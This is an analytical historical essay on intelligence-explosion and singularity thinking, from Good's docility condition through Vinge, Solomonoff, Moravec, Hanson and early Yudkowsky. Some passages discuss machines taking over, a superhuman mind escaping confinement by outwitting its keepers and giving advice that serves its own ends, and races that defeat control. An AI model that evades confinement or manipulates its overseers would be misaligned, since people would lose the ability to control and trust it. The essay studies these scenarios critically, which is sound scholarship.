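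He also considered what would happen if the machines took over and people died out. If machines cannot be conscious, their society would still be complex and interesting, but nobody would be there to find it so. Good gave this "zombie world" a utility of zero. He preferred it to the many human societies in which a few people had lived in luxury and most in misery, because he judged that those societies had negative utility.

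The zero for the worst case has to be compared with the value of the human future that the machines would replace, so it does not necessarily make the machine a safer bet than it was in 1965, when Good said only that the sign of its value was uncertain. Replacing a good future would be an enormous loss. If the future would have been worth less than nothing, extinction would be an improvement and it would hardly matter whether the machine was docile, but Good did not go that far. He was also assuming for the sake of argument that the machines felt nothing. In 1962 he had thought that perhaps they could feel, and a society of suffering machines might be worth much less than zero.

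### Asking the machine about ethics

To give a machine the right motives, people have to know what those motives are. By 1982 Good saw this as a serious obstacle, because after 2,500 years the problems of philosophy were, in words lukeprog quotes, "nowhere near solution". He wondered whether people had to solve them before designing an ethical machine. He did not rule out that people could instead build an ultraintelligent machine first "and then ask it to solve philosophical problems".

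This is circular in the same way as the docility condition, since people would need a machine that already behaved well enough to tell them what good behaviour was. Again the circularity is only partial, because the machine has to be honest about ethics, which may be easier to arrange than making it ethical in everything it does. But a machine's advice is harder to trust on ethics than on control, where people can test it, at least in part, by trying it on a weaker machine. They can test a theory of ethics only against their own moral judgement, and Good complained that 2,500 years of moral judgement had settled very little.

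Another of his ideas from 1982 avoids the circle. People would give a machine many examples of behaviour that other people called ethical, along with discussions of ethics, and the machine would work out one or more consistent general theories from them. Nobody would have to solve ethics first or trust a machine's claim to have solved it. The weakness is the one he had noticed in the perceptron and its squares. The machine could arrive at a theory that fits all the examples but goes badly wrong elsewhere.

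### "Survival" and "extinction"

In 1998 Good received the Computer Pioneer Award. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, it honoured his cryptology and statistics at Bletchley Park and his early work on Colossus, the code-breaking computer. Barrat reports that the society asked Good for a biography, and that he sent one written in the third person but nobody read it out at the ceremony. Probably only his assistant, Leslie Pendleton, knew it existed. She gave Barrat a copy after Good's death, and he made it public in his 2013 book.

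In this note Good recalled opening his 1965 paper with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. He had written that during the Cold War, and he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and wrote of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings".

Barrat calls this a U-turn. The change is smaller than the 1965 sentence alone suggests, because Good had mentioned extermination in 1959 and asked for safeguards in 1970. His opinion of governments seems to have changed more. In 1962 he expected rival machines to join up, and his 1970 article mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace" based on computerised cooperation between countries. By 1998 he expected rivalry between countries to defeat any attempt at control. If he was right, docility might not help, because a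 machine could explain how to control it and its owners could still ignore the advice for fear that a rival would get ahead.

Read literally, the corrected sentence makes extinction depend on *early* construction, so a machine built later might be safe. Good probably did not mean anything so exact, though this reading would fit his explanation, since competition stops people from waiting. The correction did not catch on. Virginia Tech, where Good had been a professor since 1967, reissued the 1965 text as a technical report in 2005, and the abstract still begins with "survival".

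### Rival states, the Amish and a merely intelligent man

The argument from competition was by then more than thirty years old. In 1966 the British writer C. Maxwell Cade put it as a dilemma, in a passage that lukeprog quotes. A country that made the huge effort of building a superhuman machine would want to use it for major policy decisions. The government could restrict the machine's information and get worse advice, or leave it unrestricted and virtually surrender the country to the machine's judgement. Cade thought somebody was bound to build one anyway, because any major nation led by such an intelligence would quickly dominate the world. Other nations would then have to hand over control as well or submit to those that had, and the process would end in a single world dictatorship.

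Cade's scenario requires neither an intelligence explosion nor a disobedient machine. Even if the machine does exactly what the government asks, the government loses control because overruling the machine would be too damaging. Good's docility condition is therefore missing from Cade's version, and adding it would not solve the problem. His argument is weakest in moving from good advice to domination. Better economic policy gives a country an advantage, but how large depends on how far behind the others are, and two countries with equally good machines might keep each other from dominating. The passage does not show that Cade had read Good, and he may have been a contemporary who reached a similar idea independently.

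The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke had certainly read Good. In *The Mind of the Machine* (Playboy, 1968), Clarke described a "chain reaction" in which machines improve themselves over generations lasting perhaps a few months, until the merely intelligent machine gives way to the ultraintelligent one. He then quoted Good's sentence about the last invention, ending it at "need make", without the condition that the machine be docile. The wording is closer to the forecast in Good's conclusions than to the earlier passage about docility, so Clarke may not have removed the condition himself.

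Clarke focused entirely on the word "need". He argued that necessity had driven almost everyone who ever lived, and that the machine would force people to think about what life was for without it. He expected full unemployment, with boredom replacing war and hunger as the great enemy. He thought people would still play chess with each other after all the grandmasters were machines.

Good had written that building the machine would be playing with fire, but that fire had "helped keep the other animals at bay". Clarke replied that this time we might be the other animals. He nevertheless described a happy ending in which the machines live apart, in the deep sea or in orbit, and a much smaller human population coexists with them, rather as the Amish do with the rest of Pennsylvania. He saw no reason why this could not be stable for centuries. But the Amish depend on a much stronger society being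 willing to leave them alone. Clarke dropped Good's condition without replacing it, and gave no reason to expect such willingness from machines whose goals would, he thought, become "wholly incomprehensible to us".

In *The Ignorance Explosion* (1974), the engineer Julius Lukasiewicz also borrowed Good's phrases. In the lines that lukeprog quotes, human survival "may depend" on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, or else the machine may take over and make the human race redundant. These lines improve on Good's assertion by softening it to a possibility, but they omit the condition that decided between the two outcomes. Lukasiewicz doubted that a "merely intelligent man" could predict the machine's impact, though he found the temptation to speculate irresistible.

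Good's association has little to do if prediction is hopeless, but people can often predict a result without being able to predict the steps that lead to it. A weak chess player cannot foresee a champion's moves but can still be fairly sure of losing. Good's condition was a prediction of this sort. It connected one property of the machine with how things would turn out for people, without requiring anyone to guess what the machine would invent.

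### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who had worked since the 1950s on how machines could learn general rules from data, gave the runaway a mathematical form in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He imagined that people had already built machines as capable as a computer scientist, and that they kept buying more of them to do computer science. His model has two equations:

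dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here *c* is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and *x* is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. *R* is the yearly spending on machines, and *A* is about 0.173, so the cost of computing halves every four years as long as *c* stays at 1.

The first equation just means that the community grows as fast as the money can add machines to it. The second contains the important assumption, that the speed at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. If the community doubles, costs halve in two years instead of four. Together the equations give

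dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the square, each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. Once the community has reached ten times its original size, it doubles in about seven months, then in three and a half, and so on. The remaining doublings take about fourteen months in total, and *c* then becomes infinite, at what Solomonoff called the "infinity point". If the yearly spending would add a tenth of the original community at the starting price (*R* = 0.1), the infinity point arrives after about 11 years. With ten times the spending it arrives in less than five years, and with a tenth of the spending it takes between 21 and 22. By his estimate of hardware costs, the 11 years would begin in about 2025.

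He did not believe in the infinity. He said that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and that computing had become steadily cheaper only because radically new technologies, such as the transistor, kept arriving. He still thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years.

In his equations, *c* can reach 100 only if the cost of computing falls by a factor of nearly 9,000. At the old rate it would fall by a factor of about seven in 11 years, and the community would grow only a little more than fourfold. Almost all of the growth therefore comes from the assumption that a hundred times as many researchers would cut costs a hundred times as fast, halving them every two weeks. Researchers would have to design, manufacture and test new hardware at that pace, and having more researchers does not by itself speed up manufacturing.

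Solomonoff did not cite Good, and his article assumes docile machines without stating docility as a condition. He assumed that people would stay in charge and that their difficulty would be keeping up. A community a hundred times as large might produce a century of inventions, from relativity to the hydrogen bomb, in a single year. He wanted the machines to help by explaining each new technology and predicting its social effects, and he thought people would be foolish to use a technology they could not understand. That view assumes that people are free to turn an invention down, which Cade's competing governments were not.

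### Moravec's heirs

The roboticist Hans Moravec did see the machines as rivals. In *Mind Children* (1988), which lukeprog quotes, he wrote that machines merely as clever as people would have enormous advantages in competition and would threaten our existence. He still favoured rushing towards them, because he expected that sooner or later a deadly virus would evolve or a large asteroid would hit the Earth. A bigger, more diverse and more competent culture could cope with bigger disasters, he argued, and since bigger disasters are also rarer, a culture that grew fast enough would have "a finite chance of surviving forever".

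The mathematics is sound. If the risk of destruction stays at 1 per cent a century, destruction is eventually certain. If it starts at 10 per cent and halves every century, the chance of surviving for ever is about 81 per cent.

Moravec thus returned to Good's opening claim of 1965 and supplied the argument that Good had left out, but what survives is now "our culture". As the title of his book suggests, he regarded the machines as children of the human mind, and they can continue the culture after the people who began it have gone. They don't need to be docile to do this, so Good's condition of docility is unnecessary. For anyone who wants people to survive too, the case for rushing is much weaker, because the machines would bring a large risk soon and protect against dangers that are mostly remote. One of the dangers on Moravec's list, the expansion of the Sun, is billions of years away.

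### How many people noticed

Nobody had founded Good's association by 1980. The earliest bodies that might qualify were the Extropy Institute, which dates from 1991, and the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found in 2000. The 1970 article briefly attracted some attention because Good let slip details of his secret wartime work with Turing. Apparently nobody cited it for its discussion of ultraintelligent machines until 2012, when Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the timeline under the name lukeprog, and Anna Salamon did.

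Good's fellow statisticians knew him for other work. In *A Conversation with I. J. Good*, Banks (1996) introduced him as a pioneer of Bayesian statistics, a co-discoverer of the fast Fourier transform and the author of about 800 papers. The introduction mentioned his interest in chess and grammar but not the ultraintelligent machine, although Barrat reports that Good talked about the origins of the 1965 paper in the interview itself.

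Clarke, however, had put the idea in a mass-market magazine, where he also quoted Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, as thinking it unreasonable that machines could become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop". Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, describe most thought on the subject before 2000 as extremely speculative, which fits Good's readers fairly well. They speculated freely about what the machines might do, but almost none of them followed up his request for work on safeguards.

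## Vinge's singularity, 1983 to 1993

Vernor Vinge wrote science fiction and worked in the mathematics department of San Diego State University. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. It had occurred to him that soon after anyone produced a human-equivalent intelligence, people would no longer be the creative force behind progress, and that what followed would be "in some sense unknowable".

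Vinge put the idea into print in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. Some science fiction writers, he said, had already run into this barrier, because they could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. An author setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. Vinge expected the future to stay recognisably human only if something went badly wrong first, whereas Good had tied human survival to building the machine early.

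Ten years later, Vinge (1993) set out his reasoning in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He told a NASA symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". According to NASA's record of the symposium, *Vision 21*, its subject was the science needed to explore and develop space over the next thousand years. Vinge admitted that he would sometimes have been more comfortable if the singularity were a thousand years away.

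### Four routes

Good had imagined one kind of machine. Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

1. People build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a superhuman entity.
3. The link between people and computers becomes so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

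Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. If each of the four had an even chance of succeeding by some date, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 94 per cent. But Vinge said that the first three depend in large part on better computer hardware. If those three succeeded or failed together, the chance would fall to 75 per cent.

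Only the first route leads to an ultraintelligent machine in Good's sense. Vinge listed the routes again in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005) and put Good's paper under artificial intelligence alone. The third and fourth routes change the inventors themselves. Enhanced people might keep inventing for as long as they liked, so whether "man" had made his last invention would depend on whether they still counted as human.

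Vinge expected progress to speed up sharply once greater-than-human minds were driving it, and he based this on the evolutionary past. Animals can solve problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to test every change in the real world. People can test ideas in their heads and discard the bad ones, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would leave the human past as far behind as humans have left the lower animals. Vinge thought that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come within the next century.

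The analogy is better than a line on a graph because it identifies a cause: failed experiments waste less at each step. But the move from natural selection to thought introduced a new method, and running the same thoughts faster only speeds that method up. A simulation is also limited by what the simulator knows. An engineer who does not know how a new material behaves cannot find out by imagining it more quickly. Machines that think faster would therefore gain most where the rules are fully known, as in chess and mathematics, and least where they have to wait for slow experiments.

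### Von Neumann's singularity and Vinge's

Vinge called the event a singularity because it would be a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He later explained that he had borrowed the word from general relativity, where it marks where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description must take over. Unlike Solomonoff's infinity point, Vinge's Singularity did not involve anything becoming infinite, and in 1998 he agreed that the word's greatest weakness was to suggest that it did.

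The mathematician Stanisław Ulam had applied the word to history before Vinge did. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir written after his friend's death, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about accelerating technology and changes in the way people live. These changes seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

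Vinge presented this as Ulam's paraphrase of von Neumann, but Ulam did not say in that sentence who used the word. The sentence comes straight after von Neumann's worry that people might stop valuing abstract science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future", so the conversation seems to have been about human interests and ways of life. Ulam did not mention thinking machines or superhuman minds in the passage.

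Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, progress would produce only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. In his version human understanding breaks down, whereas Ulam's sentence describes a breakdown in human affairs, which people might understand quite well as they lived through it. Ulam's version gives no reason to think that people would stop being the inventors, so it does not include the idea of a last invention.

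### The window from 2005 to 2030

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results within thirty years. Vinge therefore gave dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

Vinge based his predictions largely on the steady improvement of hardware. In August 1992, Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons did far more computing than generally believed, in which case computers might be too weak by a factor of ten billion.

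If computing power doubles every eighteen months, the smaller gap closes in 15 years and the larger one in 50, at about 2007 and 2042. Estimates of the brain's computing power that differ ten-million-fold therefore move the date by only 35 years, so the hardware forecast is fairly robust as long as the trend lasts. Vinge expected the software to take many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. The length of that delay can't be predicted from the hardware trend.

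As of December 2026, the thirty years in Vinge's opening claim have passed, but his window has four years left. AI systems already do part of the research that goes into their successors, though people still direct the work. The runaway "beyond any hope of control" that Vinge described has not happened, but his forecast has lasted better than Good's.

Vinge also described what people should expect to see if he was wrong about the singularity. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued against thinking machines. If either was right, or if neurons were far more powerful than generally believed, hardware might level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed to improve it. Computers would be very powerful, but none would ever "wake up". People would probably see this as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress,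 much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969. Stent himself had said that transhuman intelligence would be enough to overturn his forecast.

Searle does not really belong on this list. He denied that running a program is enough to produce understanding, but a machine without understanding could still design excellent chips. As for the sign itself, computers kept getting more powerful long after the early 2000s.

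In 1998 Vinge proposed another way his prediction could be wrong, which he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" (Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip). The most that software can achieve might grow only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of power would then add the same fixed amount, so going from a thousand times today's power to a million times would add only as much as the first thousandfold increase. Large software projects would keep failing because of their complexity.

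He suggested watching how programmers worked. If they kept writing deterministic programs, he would bet on Murphy's Law. But if they turned to less predictable, biological methods, the Singularity was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years the strongest systems might best be described in animal or biological terms. He called this errant speculation, but it was a good guess. The leading AI systems today are neural networks that learn most of their behaviour from data.

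One of the signs Vinge gave in 1993 that the singularity *was* coming was that automation would take over higher and higher levels of work until true technological unemployment arrived. This sign is harder to use, because the same thing might also happen in Stent's golden age, if machines became good enough for most jobs and then stopped improving.

### Good's machine is no longer a tool

When Vinge combined Good's two versions of the "last invention" sentence, he kept the condition that the machine be docile. He wrote that Good had captured "the essence of the runaway" but did not pursue "its most disturbing consequences". Vinge thought such a machine would not be a tool for people, any more than people are tools for rabbits or chimpanzees.

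This criticism is fair to the 1965 paper, in which Good mentioned that people might become redundant and then moved on to the machine's value. But Vinge did not cite the 1970 article in which Good asked for an association to deal with the dangers, so the criticism is less fair to Good himself.

The comparison with rabbits is weaker than it looks, because rabbits did not design people, whereas engineers have at least some influence over a machine's motives. Greater intelligence does not by itself determine who serves whom. Parents are far more intelligent than their babies and still spend years serving them, because evolution gave them the motive. Vinge needed a further argument that designers could not give the machine the right motives, or could not rely on those motives. He came closest to one when he discussed confinement and built-in rules.

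The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge called this Good's machine "with a dose of caution". He replied that a mind much faster than its keepers would have, by its own clock, a very long time to find a way round them, and that its helpful advice might serve its own ends. This bears directly on the docility condition, because Good wanted people to learn how to control the machine by asking it. But Vinge asked readers to imagine themselves locked up, which assumes that the machine wants to get out. He gave good reason to think that confinement cannot replace docility, but he did not show that a docile machine is impossible to build.

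Vinge argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind. How far this is true depends on the size of the handicap, which he did not estimate. Buyers and governments might accept a machine that was 1 per cent less capable in return for safety, but probably not one that was half as capable. Vinge did admit that obedient machines were a wonderful dream, since a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time to itself.

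If neither confinement nor rules would work, Good's promise of leisure no longer held, and the last invention would end the period in which human decisions shaped the world. Vinge thought that the time afterwards could be "pretty bad", and that extinction might not be the scariest possibility. Larger minds would still use human-level ones as tools, reversing Good's arrangement. Some of these human-level minds might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very like people, but with a single-minded dedication that would put them in a mental hospital today, and they might be the nearest thing to humans left.

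Vinge found one consolation in Good's "Meta-Golden Rule": "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He remembered hearing of it in the 1960s but could not trace the source. Most of his friends did not believe in it, and he found it hard to say what anyone would gain by following it. An intelligence explosion might supply a reason, since every machine in the series except the last will have a superior and so would gain if the custom held. But this works only if the next machine cares how its predecessor treated people, and nothing in the explosion guarantees that. *Technological Singularity*, the shorter magazine version of the paper, omits this rule and the remark about Drexler's caution.

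### Fast minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. *Weak superhumanity* is a mind like a person's that runs much faster. *Strong superhumanity* is a better kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of doggy living would "add up to any human insight".

A weakly superhuman mind running at a million times human speed would do more than 57,000 years of human thinking in three weeks, but it would not clearly meet Good's definition. Given enough time, it could do whatever a person could do, but there might be problems that no person could ever solve, and it would fail at those too.

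Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and that considering the strong kind was a better way to predict what would follow. He did not show how the weak kind would lead to the strong kind. In 1998 the philosopher Max More accepted that human-level machines were likely but thought superintelligence was much more remote. Vinge replied that, in his experience, most people found it harder to believe that machines would reach human level than that they would then go beyond it.

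The example of the dog supports More's view. Speed does not help the dog because the dog does not know how to redesign itself, and people do not yet know how to redesign themselves either. But people, unlike dogs, have a science of minds that each generation can add to. A fast human-level mind could continue that science and might eventually find a better design.

### Why nobody would stop

"But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", Vinge wrote. He argued that work would continue even if every government understood and deeply feared the threat, because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A law against such work, he thought, would only ensure that somebody else made the advances first.

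Cade had made a similar argument in 1966, but in his version the first nation to own the machine dominates the others. That claim was harder for Vinge to make, because he also held that the machine would not be anyone's tool. If Vinge was right, a nation would gain nothing by winning the race, and governments that understood this would have a strong reason to agree to stop.

His phrase "every advance" suggests an answer, since each step short of the Singularity rewards whoever takes it and nobody can tell which step will be the last safe one. Vinge expected the event to surprise even the researchers, who might think they were only "tweaking some parameters". In such a race, everyone can act sensibly at each step and still reach an outcome nobody wanted. The argument is strong against a ban by one country but weaker against an agreement among all countries, because much then depends on whether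 they can verify each other's compliance, which Vinge did not discuss.

Vinge returned to the danger in 1998 with what he called a "grim little story". Two states each believe that the first to reach superhuman intelligence will win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and the race shortens to a few final hours in which both take very big risks. He thought this might be "a real extinction event".

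Vinge called the Singularity inevitable, but he thought people would start it and could try to set the initial conditions so that it did less harm. He conceded that it might not be clear how to do so. This view comes close to the idea of a decisive transition.

### Amplifying people instead

The push he had in mind was *intelligence amplification*, making people superhumanly capable by enhancing them or linking them with computers. Vinge thought this was very likely easier to achieve than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. It was also well under way, though no one called it that. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test.

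Vinge suggested several projects that would combine people and computers. Chess tournaments could admit teams that each combined the two. Programs that advise decision-makers could also take guidance from them. Office networks could make a committee cleverer than its individual members. He expected most from the internet, and thought that computer systems would already be breaking down from complexity if their administrators could not consult each other on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Direct links to the brain were further off. Even 100 bits a second would help stroke victims, and a connection through the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second.

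In a lightly revised text of the paper, Vinge (1993) admitted that he had hoped to find some clearly safer approaches in amplification, but had not. He was sure only that amplification might provide more options. It seems to avoid Good's problem of making a strange machine docile, because the superior minds would be people, with motives that other people share and roughly understand. But an informal reviewer had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of evolution have also made people treat competition as deadly, and a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than one descended from "fang and talon".

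So a form of the docility condition applies here too. Everyone else would have to trust the first amplified people, who could not be relied on to give up their lead. Amplification may also not remain a separate path for long. If the computer improves every year and the human does not, the human contribution shrinks until the partnership is hardly different from a machine alone.

Even the best outcome Vinge could imagine troubled him. In it, people would become their own successors, and those who stayed as they were would be treated kindly and might even seem to be "masters of godlike slaves". This outcome thus still includes Good's obedient machine, though the machine may only seem obedient.

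A successor mind that never grew would start to repeat itself after a few thousand years, while one that kept growing might feel little kinship with the person it had been. Minds joined by very fast links could copy and merge parts of themselves. Vinge concluded that the new era would be too different to fit the usual frame of good and evil, which assumes separate, unchanging minds that communicate only slowly.

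### The 1998 exchange on the unknowable

In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, recorded in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, Vinge put his claim in its strongest form, saying that once machines were smarter than any human, things would be "completely unknowable beyond that point".

Three years later the economist Robin Hanson collected responses in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He had invited 34 people to comment, including Good. Thirteen did, but Good did not. Vinge replied to each, and for two weeks in September anyone could join the discussion on the email list of the Extropians, who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. Vinge was used to people who doubted that a machine could ever equal a human mind. These critics mostly accepted that one could, and disputed the claim about unknowability instead.

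Vinge had called the Singularity potentially "pretty bad", described its happiest form and expected it to be faster than any earlier technical revolution. But if nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody can know that it will be good, bad or sudden. Nobody would have a reason to try to guide it either, since there would be no basis for choosing one action over another. Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become "a mental block" for many clever people, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans who criticized anyone for trying to think further.

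Hanson also argued that any creature with a human level of thought can understand higher levels, at least in a general way. If so, comparisons with animals prove little, because people have crossed a threshold that animals have not. The physicist Michael Nielsen gave examples of goals that no intelligence could reach, and Vinge thought some of them were good examples. They let people predict some of what a superhuman mind will not do, even if people understand little of its thinking.

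Hanson addressed suddenness in *Singularity*, a message to the list. He read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors behind it. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that over the last century processors had become enormously faster without much increase in the rate of progress. The first point shows only that progress can accelerate for other reasons. The second is more awkward for Vinge, though he could have answered that computers had so far done calculations for human researchers, not replaced them. Hanson was right that the claim needed some account of *how much* faster progress would become.

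Vinge conceded a good deal. He wrote that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and that his intuition still favoured the strong claim, but that a more level-headed view had seemed increasingly plausible to him over the past five or ten years. Perhaps the conscious part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a person's but have extraordinarily good intuition to draw on. He still found a mild form of his claim very credible, namely that progress after the Singularity would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. He went on speculating about superhumans because it was fun and, if the change came slowly, "a matter of life and death".

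Hanson and the other critics had the stronger argument. The strong claim undermines itself, since the end of the human era is a prediction about what follows the singularity. It would also rule out Good's calculation, which requires at least a guess about whether the machine's value is positive or negative. The mild claim avoids both problems, but it only concerns how much people can predict. They can still predict, as Good did with his docility condition, how they will fare if a superhuman mind wants to help them, or if it does not. Such a mind's aims are therefore worth studying in advance, as Vinge in effect conceded when he called speculation a matter of life and death.

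Vinge conceded less about the speed of the transition. He still expected it to be very fast, mainly by analogy with past progress, although he hoped it would be slow because that would be "ever so much safer". But the analogy is one of the old models that he thought people would have to discard.

Yudkowsky, one of the thirteen, was enthusiastic about the Singularity and argued that it was both good and almost inevitable. Vinge wanted to agree, and took that as a reason to be careful. He noted that many successful ideologies had promised something good and called it historically inevitable, whether or not their claims were true.

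## Yudkowsky's change of aim, 1996 to 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky came across Vinge's idea in a library copy of *True Names and Other Dangers*, a collection of Vinge's stories. In a 1998 email, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalled that his first two thoughts were that Vinge was right and that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months after reading the book, at seventeen, he put an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" on the web. He wanted people to build a superhuman machine as soon as they could. By 2008 he was arguing that nobody should build one until they knew how to give it the right goals.

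Yudkowsky often revised his early essays, so later copies may not match what he first wrote. The best evidence for the original essay is the announcement that Yudkowsky (1996) sent out on 18 November. He described the essay as an attempt to drive home the "utter incomprehensibility" of beings smarter than humans, and said it included an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He called it interim because he did not claim to know what makes life worth living, but expected a superintelligence to find out. Until then, he thought, the most useful thing anyone could do was help to bring one about.

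### Four years to infinity

The essay argued for a runaway with some simple arithmetic, which Hanson copied out in September 1998 from the version then online. Computer speeds double about every two years because researchers find ways to make computers faster. Suppose that some of the researchers are themselves computers, and that they start out thinking exactly as fast as people. They take two years to double the speed of computers, and so of themselves. The next doubling takes another two years of their own time, but only one year by the calendar. The one after that takes six months, and the total is

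2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

In the series, computers' speed becomes infinite four years after they match people. In the 1998 version, Yudkowsky expected the match in about 2035. A later version has the same series but gives 2021 as the date of the match. Papworth (2005) quoted its opening lines on her blog, in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. The later version's first question also opens version 1.2.5 of the essay (2001).

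Solomonoff's model reached infinity by adding researchers, whereas Yudkowsky's made the same researchers faster. This is an improvement, because people working together have to wait for each other, so a hundred of them cannot always finish a project a hundred times sooner than one. Hanson objected that over the previous half-century the doubling time had not shrunk in proportion to the number of people working on hardware. His objection weakens Solomonoff's model more than Yudkowsky's, although both also assume that each doubling takes the same amount of work as the last.

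But even very fast researchers have to wait for the machines they design. Suppose that manufacturing a new generation of computers always takes half a year, however quickly the researchers think. The first doubling then takes 2½ years, the second 1½, the third one year and the fourth nine months. After four years, when the original series reaches infinity, the computers are only four times as fast as at the start. In general, *n* doublings take

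*n*/2 + 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years

The second term never exceeds four years, so manufacturing soon takes up almost all the time. Speed eventually doubles once every six months and never becomes infinite.

Doug Jones (1999), who worked for the Rotary Rocket Company, put this objection to Yudkowsky with a more realistic figure. Silicon wafers spend several weeks in the fabrication plant, so he estimated that AI-designed hardware would double in speed no more than once a month. Jones thought this would make the Singularity less daunting and give people time to adjust. But monthly doubling would multiply speed by about four thousand in a year, so they might not have much time. He also granted that an AI could improve its own software without waiting for new chips.

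By then Yudkowsky had already said that the series was not a forecast. Replying to Hanson the same day, Yudkowsky (1998) called it an illustration of positive feedback that "does not describe a plausible situation". He thought real progress would be faster, because the series left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He believed that with computers as powerful as a brain, and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could have a superhuman AI running within five years. He expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. These estimates reflected his confidence in himself, and he gave Hanson no evidence that could be checked.

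### Seed AI

Yudkowsky's more careful argument concerned software. He used the term *seed AI* for a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself to become more intelligent, then use the added intelligence to redesign itself again. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), he described its progress in terms of its computing power, its intelligence, and its efficiency, meaning how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of computing power. A more intelligent AI can write better code for itself, which makes it more efficient and so more intelligent still. This requires no new hardware, at least at first.

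Whether the process runs away depends on how large a further gain each gain in intelligence produces. Suppose each gain is *k* times as large as the one before. If *k* is below 1, the gains add up to 1/(1 − *k*) times the first, or ten times if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, their total grows without limit. Yudkowsky described both cases in words, saying that an AI has "bottlenecked" if its gains shrink away and has passed the "Transcend Point" if they sustain each other.

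Yudkowsky expected the worst bottleneck to come before human level, when the AI could tidy up its code but did not understand its own design. His example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had done promising work in areas from games to chip design. It could not write programs for new subjects, and Yudkowsky thought it had stalled at that point. An AI that understood its own architecture could invent new abilities, and he expected it to reach superintelligence.

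More had suggested that machines might reach human level and then stay there for a long time. Yudkowsky admitted that this could sound "almost inevitable", because all humans have roughly the same intelligence, and that level might be a barrier for any mind. He replied that people have never designed their own brains. Evolution and a blind process of growth produced them, so where those processes stopped is poor evidence of where a skilled programmer would stop. This is a good answer to More's objection, but it does not show that *k* is above 1. Yudkowsky allowed that an AI might stay at human level for as long as ten years.

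Vinge had seen some promise in amplifying human intelligence. Yudkowsky thought this worked better in fiction than as a plan, because enhanced people would have to improve the technology before it could improve them, and the surgery would have to begin in infancy. In 1998 he wrote that a few enhanced people might write the "Last Lines of Code" but would not themselves be the Singularity. On this view, people's last invention would be a program that did the rest of the inventing.

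### An institute in a hurry

*The Plan to Singularity* (1999) survives in version 1.0.10, last modified on 25 April 2001. In it Yudkowsky proposed to finish a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. These dates were his estimate of how soon the AI had to be ready to arrive before nanotechnological weapons that could wipe out all life on Earth, not of when it was most likely to be finished. Good had claimed that human survival depended on building the machine early, but he had not named the threat that Yudkowsky now supplied.

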